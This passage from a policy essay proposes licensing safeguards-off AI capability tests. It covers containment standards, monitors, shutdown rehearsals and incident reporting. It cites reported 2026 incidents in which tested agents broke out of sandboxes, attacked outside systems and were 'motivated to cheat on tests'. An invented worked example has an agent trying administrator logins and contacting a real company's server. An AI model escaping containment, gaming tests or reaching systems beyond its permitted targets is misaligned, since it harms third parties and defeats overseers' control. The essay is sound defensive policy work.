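| 4 | How to make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | The user passes screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data instead of taking a copy, and only outputs that passed a check could leave. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, its weights would have to stay inside too.

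The proposed levels don't cover model tests, but they could affect fine-tuning, which needs data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left out viruses that infect people. Other researchers fine-tuned it on 110 of those viruses, and it became modestly able to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Anyone could repeat this with public data, which the levels would not restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models can predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If that becomes common, restricting the more detailed data will achieve less.

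Their rules for running the scheme would suit AI tests better than the levels would. They want an independent board, clear definitions that leave little to local judgement, guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a neutral appeal. The rules would apply to privately funded scientists as well as government-funded ones, unlike most of the US gain-of-function policy.

### Choosing the trigger

Measured capability would be a more relevant trigger than a list of models or an amount of computing power, but Chan and colleagues say developers and policymakers have not agreed on clear boundaries for the most dangerous abilities.

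A regulator could also reach opposite conclusions about similar models depending on the kind of test it chose. Chan and colleagues cite a trial in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the tasks were all on a computer.

The US government's voluntary cyber tests use classified thresholds, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Secrecy makes a threshold harder to game, but in a licence it would leave a lab unable to tell when it needed permission.

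Removing safeguards or training a model to do harm is a more practical trigger, but the rule would need careful wording. A rule about removing trained refusals would not have covered the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which still had theirs. Even if the rule applied to removing any safeguard, it might not cover a new model that never had one. The rule could instead cover any test of a model without the safeguards it would have on release, and any training meant to make it more harmful.

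That would also apply to a student experimenting with a weak model. The law could exempt models that are clearly less capable than those anyone can already download, although officials would have to keep updating the comparison. Specialised biology tools would remain a problem. In an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so it would be very hard to find everyone who altered one.

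### Institutions, people, projects and sites

Like the select agent rules, an AI licence could set requirements for the institution, its staff, its experiments and its rooms. The institution would keep an inventory of its model versions and be responsible for accidents. Background checks would matter most for people who can use a helpful-only model, and only the riskiest projects would need approval in advance. Each site approval would have to specify the model as well as the network, because a network secure enough to contain one model may not be able to contain a later one.

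Outside test firms complicate this arrangement. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had given OpenAI's models access to the internet. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, much as in Anthropic's tests. If the developer and the firm both had licences but neither had to certify the network, each could again assume that the other had closed the connection. One named person should certify before every test that the connection is closed. The developer should also remain responsible for its model, because it could otherwise avoid the rules by hiring an outside firm.

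*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a starting point for dividing responsibility for security. Drawing on 39 experts, it considers seven security risks across six kinds of access and assigns precautions to the developer, the tester or both. The risks, which include model theft, stolen logins and access that continues after the test, mostly involve people gaining unauthorised access to a model. The framework, which Google supported, came out two months before the Hugging Face attack, and a licence would also need to cover the risk of a model escaping.

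### Containment standards since July

Several governments have published advice on containment since the break-ins. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued in November 2026, comes closest to a standard for hazardous elicitation because it covers cyber tests run with safeguards reduced or disabled. It tells testers to work out how agents could misuse their tools, use passwords that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

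*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and reporting incidents. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reports that in Canada, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute have written federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage they can do. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) sets out plans for practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

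A licence could make such advice binding, much as the select agent rules do for the biosafety manual. It would also have to specify when a test may use the internet. 杨 reports in *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构* that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that some models may need controlled access to the real internet, because a test should resemble the threat it measures. Irregular has an interest in selling such tests, but a regulator could still allow internet access as an exception requiring separate approval.

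Better barriers would not remove the reason agents had for breaking out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra wants minimum standards to ensure that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, so a licence could require it only as a research aim.

### Telling victims

A victim can't ask the owner of the models that attacked it what the agents took, or whether they are still running, until it knows who the owner is. Hugging Face didn't know for days whose models had attacked it.

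Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of repairs, and provide the details later. They would allow longer deadlines for many incidents, including those like the Hugging Face attack. Longer deadlines may be fine for reports to a regulator, but a victim has to change its passwords immediately. The gain-of-function policy's 24-hour limit would be a reasonable maximum for telling victims. It should run from the first credible sign that an agent has reached someone else's system, since a company could otherwise extend the deadline by investigating slowly.

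Some victims will be hard to find. After AISI's accident, it worked with the software site GitHub to remove what the agents had left, suspend their account and notify users. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that other organisations may have no process for this. Covino and colleagues propose verifiable identifiers for AI agents that interact with critical infrastructure. Wider use of these identifiers could help a victim trace an agent to its operator, unless the agent had removed its identifier.

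### Reporting in good faith

To encourage labs to report their own mistakes, an AI licence could waive fines for accidents that a lab reports on time, while still making it compensate victims. A lab that had ignored an earlier warning would get no protection. Aviation provides a useful model. An American pilot who tells NASA about an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

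The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 companies associated with Nvidia, has a similar proposal for sharing information about incidents without blame, according to the design firm ZURB. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when ZURB described the alliance. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws let companies combine their reports and remove names. Such reports would work well for near misses, which are useful mainly for the patterns they reveal. They would be useless during an accident, because a regulator can't stop a test without knowing who is running it.

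### A duty to test

Arnold and Llerena point out that a reporting rule can discourage testing, just as a licence can, unless the law also sets a minimum for risk assessments. The law could require developers to test any model more capable than their last one, with its safeguards off, before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. Covino and colleagues similarly want the US government's voluntary framework to apply once a company starts using a model internally.

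STREAM would help expose weak tests, because readers could see how many times the developer ran each test and what result it would have accepted as evidence of danger. The regulator would also have to set a minimum level of testing effort and have an outside team repeat some of the tests. Smaller developers might need financial help. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend public funding for shared research environments so that small laboratories can comply with the data rules they propose, and a shared test site could help small developers in the same way.

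### Suspending work and keeping the measurements

AISI has already suspended some of its own testing in this way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July accident and committed to three changes before restarting. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months after the accident. AISI had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre but set its own conditions, whereas under a licence someone else would set them.

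A regulator would also need to decide in advance how serious an event must be. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when losing control of a model should trigger an emergency response. The following scale is only an illustration:

- If one agent gets past an internal barrier, the lab stops the run and reports a near miss.
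- If it happens again, or staff can't explain it, that type of test stops at that site.
- If agents reach an outside system, all hazardous tests at the site stop. The company may not release the model or expand its internal use.
- If the company hides an accident or can't contain the model, it loses its licence. The model goes into encrypted storage at another approved site, where an outside team can still test it.

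The last of these takes control of the tests away from the company but keeps the results available to the public. If someone had stolen a copy of the model, officials would still need to know what it could do.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a lab hires an outside firm to measure the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its classifiers off. The companies, regulator, events and deadlines in this example are invented, but some of the conditions come from real rules and proposals.

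Both companies already have licences, so their application covers only this test. The lab names the model version, lists the safeguards that will be off and explains what it will decide from the results. Following STREAM, it states which result would count as evidence that the model lacks the ability. It asks for 200 attempts, gives a date for deleting the transcripts and names the 14 people who will be able to read them. The firm supplies a network map showing every route out, and an analysis of how agents might misuse their tools, as the Australian guidance recommends.

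Two officials and an outside adviser with no ties to either company have ten working days to decide. They ask why the agents need a live connection to a software library, and the firm replaces it with a sealed copy. They approve 60 attempts and will allow the rest only if the first results are unclear. If they miss the deadline, the lab can take the application to an independent appeals officer. The guaranteed deadline and the appeal, though not the numbers, follow Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for pathogen data.

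ComplexDiscovery distinguishes failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and test design in the summer's accidents. Before the test starts, the firm has to show an inspector that it has dealt with each of them:

| Possible failure | Check before the start | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds a way through the barrier | The model tries to escape under close supervision | Anthropic's rules for outside testers |
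| Someone has left a connection open | The inspector tries to reach the internet from the test machines | Anthropic's rules require a check; using an inspector is an illustration |
| A fictional target has a real company's name | The firm compares every name with registered domains | Illustration |
| Agents attack something outside the exercise | The prompt lists the permitted targets, and passwords expire after each run | Anthropic's rules and the Australian guidance |
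| Impossible tasks encourage cheating | The firm shows that every task has a solution | Anthropic's rules |
| Staff can't stop the test quickly | The firm rehearses an emergency shutdown | Australian guidance |

On the second day, a monitor detects an agent trying to log in to the software library as an administrator. The monitor blocks the command, ends the run and alerts both companies. Staff can't show that the alert is false, so they pause all the other runs. They then find in the logs that a different agent had sent several requests to a real company's server an hour earlier.

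| Who has to act or be told | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the firm rule out a real problem or pause the test | 30 minutes from the alert | OpenAI's own rule since July |
| The company whose server the agent contacted | 24 hours from the first sign of contact | Illustration |
| The regulator, in a short notice | 24 hours from the alert | Borrowed from US gain-of-function policy |
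| Other licensed sites that use the same software | 3 days | Illustration |
| The regulator, in a full report | 30 days | Two-stage reporting from Arnold and Llerena; the number is an illustration |

The regulator suspends tests of this model at the site. The firm closes the route, replaces all its passwords and keys, and repeats the supervised escape attempt. An inspector checks the whole network before allowing a restart nine days later. Until then the lab can't release the model, but it may move the test to another approved site. Both companies reported on time, so they pay no fine, but they must cover the other company's costs.

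The 60 attempts give a clear result, and the lab doesn't ask for more. The firm's access to the model ends the same day. The firm wipes the test machines, and the lab keeps one encrypted set of transcripts for a year in case someone questions the result. The lab publishes its report in the STREAM format and sends the sensitive details to the regulator, which adds a statement that it has examined them.

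The review and checks delay the first run by about two and a half weeks, but the lab could avoid much of that delay by applying before it finishes training the model. When the lab trains a more capable model, the site's approval no longer applies, and the firm has to repeat the escape attempt with the new model.
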